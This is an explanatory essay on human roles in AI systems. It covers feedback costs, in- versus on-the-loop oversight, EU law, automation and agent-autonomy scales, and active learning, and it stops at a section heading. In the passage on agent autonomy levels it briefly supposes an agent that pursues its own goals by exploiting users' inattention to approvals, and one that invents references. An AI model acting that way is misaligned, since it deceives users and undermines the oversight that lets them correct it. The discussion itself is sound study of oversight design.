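A ranking is supposed to take less effort than a demonstration and carry less information. For written text, measured times mostly support the difference in effort. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators compared two summaries much faster than they wrote a critique or an ideal summary, and they wrote critiques faster than ideal summaries. The paper excludes times above seven minutes, which may have hidden some of the slowest writing. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports about six minutes to compare four answers to a question, which yields six pairs, and cites another project's figure of about 15 minutes for writing one answer.

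The pattern doesn't hold for every task. Koppol and colleagues timed 144 people, half of whom taught a program to land a simulated spacecraft and half to caption images. In the landing task, choosing the better of two videos took longer than demonstrating a landing, perhaps because people had two videos to watch. In the captioning task, the time needed to type a caption didn't differ significantly from the time needed to choose between two. In both tasks, people took longest to mark the best part of an attempt or the part of an image that justified a caption, and they also rated this job the most demanding. However, the demonstrations were unusually easy, since landing needed only four controls and a caption only one word.

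Much of the time a judgement takes can go into reading the material. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The researchers had a model rewrite the disliked passages and trained a small language model to prefer the rewrites. In comparisons judged by people, the trained model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained only on the choices between answers. That gap would mean winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points.

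Reasons can take a long time to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute per judgement, then about five minutes more to talk through their reasoning. Ticking boxes while reading takes much less effort than giving a spoken account afterwards, although a taxonomy might class both as "explanation".

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons when training language models. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, it was better to give comparisons a growing share of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. But comparisons alone did badly, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often gave an answer without any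 working. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations before starting on comparisons improved the mathematics results by 15–20%.

In their main experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. The prices they found for human work were close, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, though they came from different projects. When they simulated other prices, including demonstrations at five and ten times the cost of comparisons, it was still usually best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and used machine-written examples for some tasks.

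## Is the person's part in a decision necessary or corrective?

Once a model is in use, people take part in particular decisions, and writers often describe them as in, on or out of the loop. An annotator who compares chatbot answers, by contrast, never decides what the chatbot will tell a particular user.

### Commanding an attack or calling it off

This vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", sorted weapons by the human operator's role. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can attack without a command, but the operator can call the attack off. With humans out of the loop, it attacks without any human action.

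The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose an operator freezes for ten seconds while an unidentified aircraft approaches. A weapon that needs a command doesn't fire, but one that fires unless someone objects may already have fired. Baum and Laux note that this difference bears directly on whether the use of force is lawful.

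### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux think the image of a position "in" or "on" a loop obscures more than it clarifies, so they define both terms by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can't produce an effective output without that person's contribution. This role is necessary, and they compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces effective outputs without outside intervention, but that person could prevent, change or override an output, or alter the process itself. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

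In the eye clinic, a doctor who must approve each result before the patient receives it is a gate. If the clinic sends every result at midnight and the doctor can change it before then, the doctor is a switch. A time limit can turn a gate into a switch. If a request for approval counts as granted after an hour without a reply, the doctor has only a veto. Numbered scales of automation put approval and veto on neighbouring steps, which in Baum and Laux's view makes a difference in kind look like a difference in degree.

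The definitions apply to the whole process, not to a single case. Suppose the doctor with the midnight deadline changes one patient's result at eleven. The doctor was necessary for that result, but all the others would have gone out anyway. Someone who saw only that case couldn't tell whether the doctor's role was necessary or corrective.

A correction can target the output, the model, another worker, the software that worker uses, or the way the organisation runs the process. For example, a manager who notices that graders are approving results too quickly and gives them more time is on the loop without changing any result.

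### Before, during or after the decision

Baum and Laux divide corrective roles into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory ones. A synchronous corrector can act before an output takes effect, whether the time available is a second or a week. An asynchronous corrector reviews results that have already taken effect, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes the system's later behavior by adjusting its settings or ordering retraining. An anticipatory corrector sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the model may never clear a patient who has had eye surgery.

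Every design choice limits what a system can do later, so anticipatory correction must be distinguished from ordinary design. According to Baum and Laux, limits count as anticipatory correction only if they are open to revision, apply to a live system, and suit a particular setting. A referral threshold that the clinic reviews every quarter meets these conditions, unlike one that the manufacturer has fixed permanently.

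Only a synchronous corrector, who intervenes while the decision is being made, can change the result for a given patient. If a clinic tells a patient on Monday that a diseased eye is healthy, an audit on Friday is too late for that patient, though it may protect next week's patients. Even so, Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves and may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to correct each step.

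### Judging separately or through the system

Two people with the same causal role in a decision can differ greatly in how well they check the model. A doctor who studies a photograph before seeing the model's grade may well disagree with the grade, while one who only sees the photograph with the model's shading on top may repeat the model's errors.

Baum and Laux therefore ask separately whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. If so, they call the arrangement complementary. If the judgement couldn't have had the same content without the system, they call it hybrid. Either kind can occur with the person in the loop or on the loop, which gives four combinations.

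| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon operates with AI-labelled tissue displayed in their field of view |
| On the loop | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard | An intensive-care doctor can override an early-warning system after long experience with it |

The intensive-care system raises alerts by itself, and the doctor can override its priorities or act on a case it has missed. But long use of the system has shaped the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger, so the doctor may overlook the same cases as the system. Oversight requires some ability to assess a system independently, and this kind of familiarity weakens that ability.

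Baum and Laux accept that the test is a matter of degree. The words "in principle" also make it easy to pass. Any judge could sentence a defendant without a risk score, since judges did so before such scores existed. But a judge who has just seen a high score may not be able to ignore it. Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen (2019), who found that risk assessments systematically changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse.

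### Who has the authority to decide?

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by who has authority over the decision. It calls a system human-in-the-loop when the AI decides and takes people's input into account. In its example, a video recommender chooses what to show, and people correct it when it recommends something unsuitable.

In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person decides and the AI assists. For example, a doctor prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's painful knee, and a program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The doctor may reply that relieving the pain comes first, or may change the prescription because they hadn't known about the diabetes. Either way, the doctor makes the decision, and would be treating the patient even without the program.

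The two kinds of system also need different evaluations and carry different risks. For the recommender, it may be enough to measure how often the program is right. An accurate medical program is useless if the doctor ignores it, so its evaluators have to look at what happens to patients. Natarajan and colleagues also consider it essential to remove components one at a time and see how the overall result changes. The recommender's developers have to guard against malicious corrections, while the doctor needs to understand the program's suggestions well enough to know when to trust them.

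Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues classify machine teaching differently from Natarajan and colleagues because they consider different choices. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues consider training, and say the human expert has control. Natarajan and colleagues apply this criterion to decisions, and group machine teaching with active learning as human-in-the-loop, where the AI has control and people only guide it. An ophthalmologist, for example, can direct every step of a model's training without deciding any patient's referral.

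The clash over names is harder to resolve, because the two papers use "human-in-the-loop" for different systems. Baum and Laux would say that a judge who uses a risk score is in the loop, because there is no sentence until the judge passes one. Natarajan and colleagues would call the same system AI-in-the-loop, because the judge has the authority. They use "human-in-the-loop" for systems where the AI decides and people make corrections, most of which Baum and Laux would call on the loop. A hospital that buys a "human-in-the-loop" product could therefore get one in which doctors approve every result or one in which they occasionally correct a few.

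### Four cases under both schemes

The table applies both schemes to four cases. Baum and Laux discuss the judge and emergency braking, while Natarajan and colleagues discuss the recommender, fraud alerts and city driving. The remaining entries follow from their criteria.

| Case | Baum and Laux | Natarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge using a risk score | In the loop | AI-in-the-loop |
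| Video recommender that people can correct | On the loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| Fraud alerts that staff confirm | In the loop, if the bank waits for confirmation before acting | Human-in-the-loop |
| Car with emergency braking | On the loop in advance, if the driver can adjust the settings | AI-in-the-loop, for city driving as a whole |

The recommender fits the causal scheme easily because the program fills the page whether or not anyone corrects it. A person who removes a video before viewers see it is a synchronous corrector, while a person whose complaint changes only later recommendations is an asynchronous one.

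Fraud detection is harder to classify. Natarajan and colleagues list it as a task to automate, in which the AI flags suspicious payments and people confirm the flags. Yet if the bank freezes a card only after an employee agrees, the employee seems to have the authority. The classification makes sense if the task is to find suspicious payments and freezing the card is a separate decision.

The causal test needs the same clarification. The program raises alerts on its own, so no employee is in the loop for that step. Employees are in the loop for the freeze if the bank waits for them before freezing the card, and on the loop if the bank freezes it at once and they can lift the freeze. They have no part in payments that the program lets through without an alert.

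Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct it in the moment. A driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they engage is an anticipatory corrector. If the manufacturer has fixed those settings, the driver fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions and is out of the loop in the older vocabulary.

Natarajan and colleagues classify driving in dense traffic as a human task in which AI helps to avoid collisions. They also say that part of an activity can belong to a different class from the whole. For instance, general medical diagnosis needs a person in charge, but one part of it, identifying drug interactions, suits automation. Similarly, a driver can control a journey without making every braking decision.

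### Hard cases for the causal definitions

A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it is. A clerk who approves 400 files a day without opening them is in the loop, because no file can proceed without that approval. A person can therefore be in the loop without exercising good judgement.

Baum and Laux apply this rule less clearly to batches. They describe decisions that take effect only after a batch review as synchronous correction with a delay. But if a batch can't be released until someone reviews it, the review is a mandatory sign-off, so the person's part is necessary. It is corrective only if the batch is released on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

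When a person silently monitors a system while it makes no errors, the outputs are the same whether the person is attentive or asleep. Baum and Laux accept that watching makes no causal difference to those outputs, but they still value it because an attentive monitor would have stopped a bad one. An organisation can't tell from the outputs whether a monitor was attentive, so it would have to test the monitor, perhaps by inserting a known error.

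The definition of a person in the loop also refers to one individual. If any of five doctors can approve a result, no single doctor is necessary. The definition works only if it applies to the role rather than the person who fills it.

Services that divide their cases between people and software are also hard to classify. In Scotland's eye screening, software can clear healthy eyes without the human graders, so the graders aren't in the loop of the whole service. They aren't simply on the loop either, because the photographs the software sends them get no final grade until they act. The definitions apply clearly only if we treat the service as two processes, with the graders necessary in one and absent from the other.

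Baum and Laux acknowledge that the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic but lets the driver override it, so the driver is on the loop for routing.

A video service can change the viewer's role by turning on autoplay. If a film starts only when the viewer clicks on it, the viewer is in the loop for what plays. With autoplay, the next film starts unless the viewer stops it, so the viewer is on the loop. The setting doesn't change the viewer's role in the decision about which films appear on the page.

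### What the distinction means in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, depends partly on where the boundary lies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Baum and Laux say the natural reading is that a human must be in the loop.

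Baum and Laux point to the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. A lender might argue that its clerk makes the decision and that the score is only one input. If the score is the decision, however, a clerk who signs the refusal afterwards has no part in making it.

Article 22 also has exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where one applies, the safeguards may include a right to obtain human intervention. A person who reconsiders an automated refusal at the applicant's request has a corrective role, so Article 22 relies on both necessary and corrective roles.

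The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

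Baum and Laux argue that a prepared overseer can protect people better than a merely formal human step. Suppose one lender has a clerk who confirms every refusal in seconds. Another issues refusals automatically but employs a trained overseer who knows where the model tends to fail and has the time and authority to reverse its decisions. The second lender may well protect applicants better, yet Article 22, read literally, applies only to that lender, which therefore needs an exception.

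This is a good argument against relying on the clerk's click. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its own law with a section called *Automated individual decision-making*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This rule makes it less useful for the lender to have a clerk click without considering the decision, though somebody still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

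The argument works less well as an interpretation of Article 14. Baum and Laux say that oversight is always corrective, but the article makes human confirmation necessary for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police, border, migration and asylum uses can be exempt. The article also warns about automation bias, particularly in systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, who are normally in the loop.

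Baum and Laux can reply that one person may hold both roles, making the decision and supervising the system that informs it. They admit this creates a conflict, because someone who is part of a process has less distance from it. They suggest having a different person review patterns across many decisions, or building software that shows the decision-maker when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

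Article 14 isn't binding yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, citing delays to technical standards and national supervision arrangements that had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

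Article 22 already applies, but a wider reform of the GDPR could still change it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop a proposed restructuring of the article. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but have yet to settle the reform with the European Parliament.

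Whatever the law requires, necessary and corrective roles use human effort differently. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and can pay for two hours of human review each day. If a person must approve every decision, each one gets about seven seconds. An overseer who only corrects decisions could spend three minutes on each of 40, which is enough time to read a file properly, but nobody would review the other 960.

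## How do levels of automation grade human control?

A lender has many options between requiring a clerk to approve every decision and letting an overseer reverse only a few. Its software could list the possible decisions, recommend one, or make one provisionally and wait for an objection. Engineers have ranked such arrangements by level of automation since the 1970s.

### Ten levels for undersea machines

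Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known ranking of automation levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Deep diving was killing people, and remotely controlled arms were still clumsy. A computer could take over routine movements, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator planned the job, watched, and took back control if something went wrong.

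Many later writers use the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases that version and applies it to the eye clinic.

| Level | What the computer does | In the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor reads the photograph and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The program lists every possible follow-up |
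| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the two that best fit the photograph |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a referral |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the referral once the doctor clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the referral at midnight unless the doctor cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the referral and notifies the doctor |
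| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the referral, and the doctor can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | It notifies the doctor only of cases it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It handles all referrals without the doctor |

The level number combines three different changes. From level 2 to level 4, the computer narrows the doctor's options. Between levels 4 and 7, it gains the power to act without the doctor. From level 7 to level 9, the doctor receives less information about what the computer has done.

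### Grading four functions separately

The ten levels mainly describe how a system decides and acts. Parasuraman and colleagues divide its work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying that decision out. A designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Two eye clinics might set them like this:

| Function | Clinic A | Clinic B |
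|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: a technician aims the camera and checks that the photograph is sharp | High: the camera aligns itself and retakes blurred photographs |
| Analysing it | High: the model marks damage and calculates a score | Low: a doctor grades the photograph unaided |
| Selecting a decision | Low: a doctor chooses the follow-up without a recommendation | High: software applies a fixed rule to the doctor's grade |
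| Acting | High: software books the appointment and writes to the patient | Low: a receptionist telephones the patient |

Both clinics automate two functions and leave two to people, so an average would rate them the same. But the doctor at Clinic A can refer a worried patient with a borderline score, while the doctor at Clinic B can't, because the rule makes the decision. The clinics also need to guard against different errors. At Clinic A, the doctor may also miss a haemorrhage that the model leaves unmarked. At Clinic B, a tired doctor may enter the wrong grade, which the software turns into the wrong decision.

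Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Designers should therefore judge each level first by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Automatic marking at Clinic A might save the doctor an hour a day but, after ten years, leave fewer doctors who can find a faint haemorrhage by themselves.

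Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from real life. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems of people who design real operating environments. It is therefore safer to use the four functions as a checklist for describing a clinic than as a way to predict how its doctors will perform.

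### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine a user asking the same agent at each level for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

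At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. The interface must give the user a quick way to ask for help, such as a keyboard shortcut, and require the user's approval before the agent takes any action. The agent can still overstep if it fails to recognise that a choice, such as which data source to trust, calls for the user's judgement.

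At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses data. They need a shared document, regular progress updates and a way for the user to take over any task. New users may not know which tasks to hand over, and the agent may repeat the same searches or invent references until the user notices.

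At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent runs the project for long periods and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take over. A good interface therefore has to show the user the right question at the right time. If the agent asks too late, one answer can force it to redo many earlier steps.

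At level 4, the user is an approver and hears from the agent only when it can't proceed alone, for example when it needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. Before the work starts, the user should be able to list the actions that require approval. Users may stop reading what they approve, and an agent with goals of its own could exploit their inattention. The agent may also misjudge which actions are consequential, and the passwords it stores create a security risk.

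At level 5, the human is an observer who can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch. The agent works around every obstacle until the report is finished, and small errors can build up over many steps. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest this level might be useful in sealed test environments, or with material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

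The role names can be misleading. An approver at level 4 may approve far fewer actions than an operator at level 1, because at level 1 every action the agent proposes has to wait for the operator. In the example, the level 4 agent asks the user for an access key to an analysis tool, but if the user doesn't supply one, it can still finish the report by changing its method.

### Autonomy as a design choice

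Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision the developer makes, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a program that can only do arithmetic run all day unsupervised. If they are right, a company can't excuse a lack of human control as the unavoidable result of a better model.

Their proposed test separates autonomy from capability less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and classes it as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that fails because it is bad at research would therefore get a low autonomy level, even if its developer designed it never to consult anyone. Lowering the required success rate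 could raise the same agent's level.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) list these five levels alongside three other scales in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of criteria and tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels of driving automation to grade an agent by the range of tasks it can do without oversight. Morris and colleagues (2023) name their levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Their "consultant" is an AI at level 2 that helps only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user and the AI runs the project, so a "consultant-level" agent could mean either arrangement.

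The third rival scale, from the OECD, has only four grades. The system may just make recommendations, act if a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act without human involvement.

### From approval to veto

On the older scale, the system needs a person's approval to act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. Baum and Laux object that this change from a necessary human role to a corrective one is numbered as just another increment. Their objection is strong because no other step on the scale changes what happens when the person does nothing.

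The numbering does not show other differences either. At level 7, the doctor learns of a referral only after the program has sent it, too late to prevent it. Level 6 sets no minimum veto period, so the doctor may not have time to use the veto.

The OECD's scale avoids the main problem by grading approval ("human-in-the-loop") and veto ("human-on-the-loop") separately. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) puts both in the same level. It bases its five levels on four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into smaller ones, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works together. Levels 5 and 6 of the older scale both fall under its "delegated executor" level, an AI that carries out assigned tasks. A software team could thus replace required approval with a veto and report no change in the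 agent's level.

Even so, listing which of the four authorities an agent has is more informative than stating its level. Four yes-or-no authorities can combine in 16 ways, but the five levels use only four of them. For example, an agent that may start a repair task but not carry it out doesn't fit any level.

### What designers and regulators can do with a level

Baum and Laux regard their causal distinction as a complement to such scales, which still have practical uses. A scale gives designers a list of options that are easy to overlook. For example, a clinic choosing between manual grading and full automation may not have considered a program that shows the doctor the two most likely grades.

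A regulator can use a level as an upper limit. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and an outside body would test it. Adding a tool that can change a database, for instance, would require a new certificate. Safety testers could also use the levels to focus their work, concentrating on long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents and on how well level 2 and 3 agents judge when to ask for feedback.

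But an agent's level doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues judge a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself to be about as risky as a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A rule that limited agents to level 4 would ban only the level 5 agent. The rule would be more useful if it also specified which actions need approval, what happens if nobody responds, and how long a person has to object.

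### What work is left for people?

A higher level of automation doesn't tell a clinic how many hours its staff will still have to work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of the effort that remains when a person works with an AI agent:

human effort = specifying + verifying + correcting + decomposing

The person has to specify what they want, verify the agent's output, correct its errors, and decompose the task into pieces the agent can handle. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of these are "novel", meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. If specifying a novel decision costs one unit of effort, the total H is:

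H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three c terms are the average human effort per decision spent on verifying, correcting and decomposing. A better agent reduces the numbers in the brackets. But as long as any of them stays above zero, in this model a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

Liang's simulations give a rough idea of how much human effort each activity takes, though they leave out decomposing. In one simulation, where 30% of decisions are novel and the agent is fairly error-prone, the person spends about 840 units of effort per 1,000 decisions: 300 on specifying, 50 on verifying and 490 on correcting. With a more capable agent that catches most of its own errors, the total falls to about 360, of which 300 is still specifying. Nearly all the saving comes from fewer errors to correct.

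The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what happens if each one fails.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many later decisions, so specifying takes much less effort |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent can partly predict some decisions, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
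| Verifying means inspecting the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can reduce verifying to a fixed cost |
| The person knows what they want | If they find out as they go, they have more to do. If the agent pursues its own goals, the model doesn't apply |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Novel decisions may become rarer, and specifying may grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

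Liang concedes that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during a task. Liang defends the assumption about verifying by arguing that any meaningful check must cover some fraction of the output. That is true for a clinic that wants to catch every wrong result, but a clinic that only wants to estimate its error rate needs roughly the same sample, perhaps a few hundred photographs, whether it screens 10,000 people or 100,000.

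Human effort can also grow in proportion to a task's length and still be very small. Liang considers a person who checks an agent's work often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of being error-free. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the person has to check every four steps. At 99% it is every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. A task of 1,000 steps would then need about 250, 45 or 4 checks, respectively.

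### How people supervise a coding agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. By default, it required users to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

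Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The user's causal role thus changes from necessary, since each action needed their approval, to corrective.

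This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that individual users changed, because people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

The reasons for stopping fit Liang's list of human tasks fairly well. When the agent stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, both of which require the person to specify what they want. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures come from one company's product, used mostly for software, and a Claude model classified the reasons.

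A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It separates planning decisions, about what to do, from execution decisions, about how to do it. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single autonomy score would not show this difference, or the one between the two eye clinics.

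The agent also did more work per instruction for users who appeared more expert. A message from an apparent novice at the task typically led to about five actions, while one from an apparent expert led to about 12. The number of messages a user sends would therefore be a poor measure of how much work they direct.

In August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default on several Claude Code plans from user approval of each action to an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. The ten-level scale has no step for a second program approving actions. By the time of the change, 25% of interactive sessions already started with the permission prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

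Users who saw the prompts approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Fatigue may explain part of the gap, though most of the individual actions were probably harmless. A plan determines many later actions, so a minute reading a plan may give the user more control than a minute approving single commands.

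## Which training examples deserve a person's time?

The value of a minute of human work also varies during training. Once the eye clinic's model recognises ordinary healthy retinas, a thousand more labels for them will improve it very little. Active learning tries to use limited labelling time on the examples that will improve the model most. Nobody knows beforehand how much a label will help, so the program ranks the unlabelled examples by something it can calculate, usually the model's uncertainty about them.

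### Three measures of uncertainty

Suppose the model sorts photographs into three classes: healthy, diabetic retinopathy and some other eye disease. For each photograph it gives every class a probability p, and the three add up to 1. If p₁ is the highest and p₂ the second highest, the usual scores are:

least confidence = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the classes

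The program asks for the photograph with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy.

| Photograph | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Margin picks A, because its two leading classes are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy pick B, because its leading class gets only 40%. With two classes, all three scores rank the photographs in the same order, so the choice of score matters only with three or more.

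None of these scores includes the time needed to label an example. If B takes the ophthalmologist four minutes and the others take one, entropy per minute is 1.12 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.57 for C. A now ranks first, and B ranks below even C, which the model is already fairly sure about. Dividing by minutes assumes that a bit of uncertainty is worth the same wherever it occurs. Choosing the best ratio each time also takes only the next label into account, and Sporring notes that this is not, in general, the best plan for a whole budget.

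Even so, accounting for the effort each label takes can help a lot. Sporring describes CEREALS, by Mackowiak and colleagues (2018), which chooses regions of street photographs to label. To reach 95% of the score of a model trained on every label, choosing by entropy alone took about 34% of the clicks needed to label everything. Also using a prediction of how many clicks each region would need reduced this to about 17%, and using the true click counts would have reduced it to under 15%. But this was a simulation that used existing labels in place of an annotator, so it measured recorded clicks rather than the time people spent labeling.

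### When uncertainty misleads

A model can be uncertain because it has seen too few similar photographs, or because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to grade. A label helps only in the first case, but entropy can be equally high in both. A method called BALD, by Houlsby and colleagues (2011), tries to separate them by keeping several candidate models that all fit the labels so far:

BALD score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

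With two classes, disease and health, a blurred photograph scores 1 − 1 = 0 if every candidate gives it a 50% chance of disease. If half the candidates give a second photograph a 100% chance of disease and the other half give it 0%, the average is again 50%, but the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The program selects the second photograph for a person to label, because its label will rule out half the candidates.

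Asking for labels in batches creates another problem. The twenty most uncertain photographs might all have the same glare from the same camera, and after the first label the other nineteen would add little. Diversity sampling spreads the batch out. It represents each photograph as a list of numbers, or features, so that similar photographs lie close together. A common version then picks the photograph that is farthest from anything already labelled:

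next example = the unlabelled x with the largest value of (distance from x to its nearest labelled example)

Used alone, this rule can also waste time. It might select an accidental photograph of an eyelid because it looks very different from every retina. Many methods therefore combine diversity with uncertainty. BatchBALD, a later version of BALD, scores a whole batch together so that overlapping examples don't count twice.

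Errors that a model makes with high confidence are the hardest to find. Suppose the first labelled eye photographs include no case of a rare disease, and the model scores every eye with that disease as healthy with 98% confidence. A program that queries only the most uncertain photographs may never show one of these eyes to the ophthalmologist. In an example from tutorial slides titled *active learning*, querying the point nearest the boundary between two classes leads to an error rate of 5%, even with unlimited labels, although the best possible boundary has an error rate of 2.5%. The slides add that this happens in practice.

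Active selection also leaves the clinic with an unrepresentative set of labels. A model will perform worse on photographs chosen for their difficulty than on those of ordinary patients. Farquhar and colleagues (2021), whom Sporring cites, correct for this using the probability that the program would select each example, but they found that removing the bias does not necessarily help train deep networks. Setting aside a random sample to measure performance is simpler.

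### Four assumptions about the oracle

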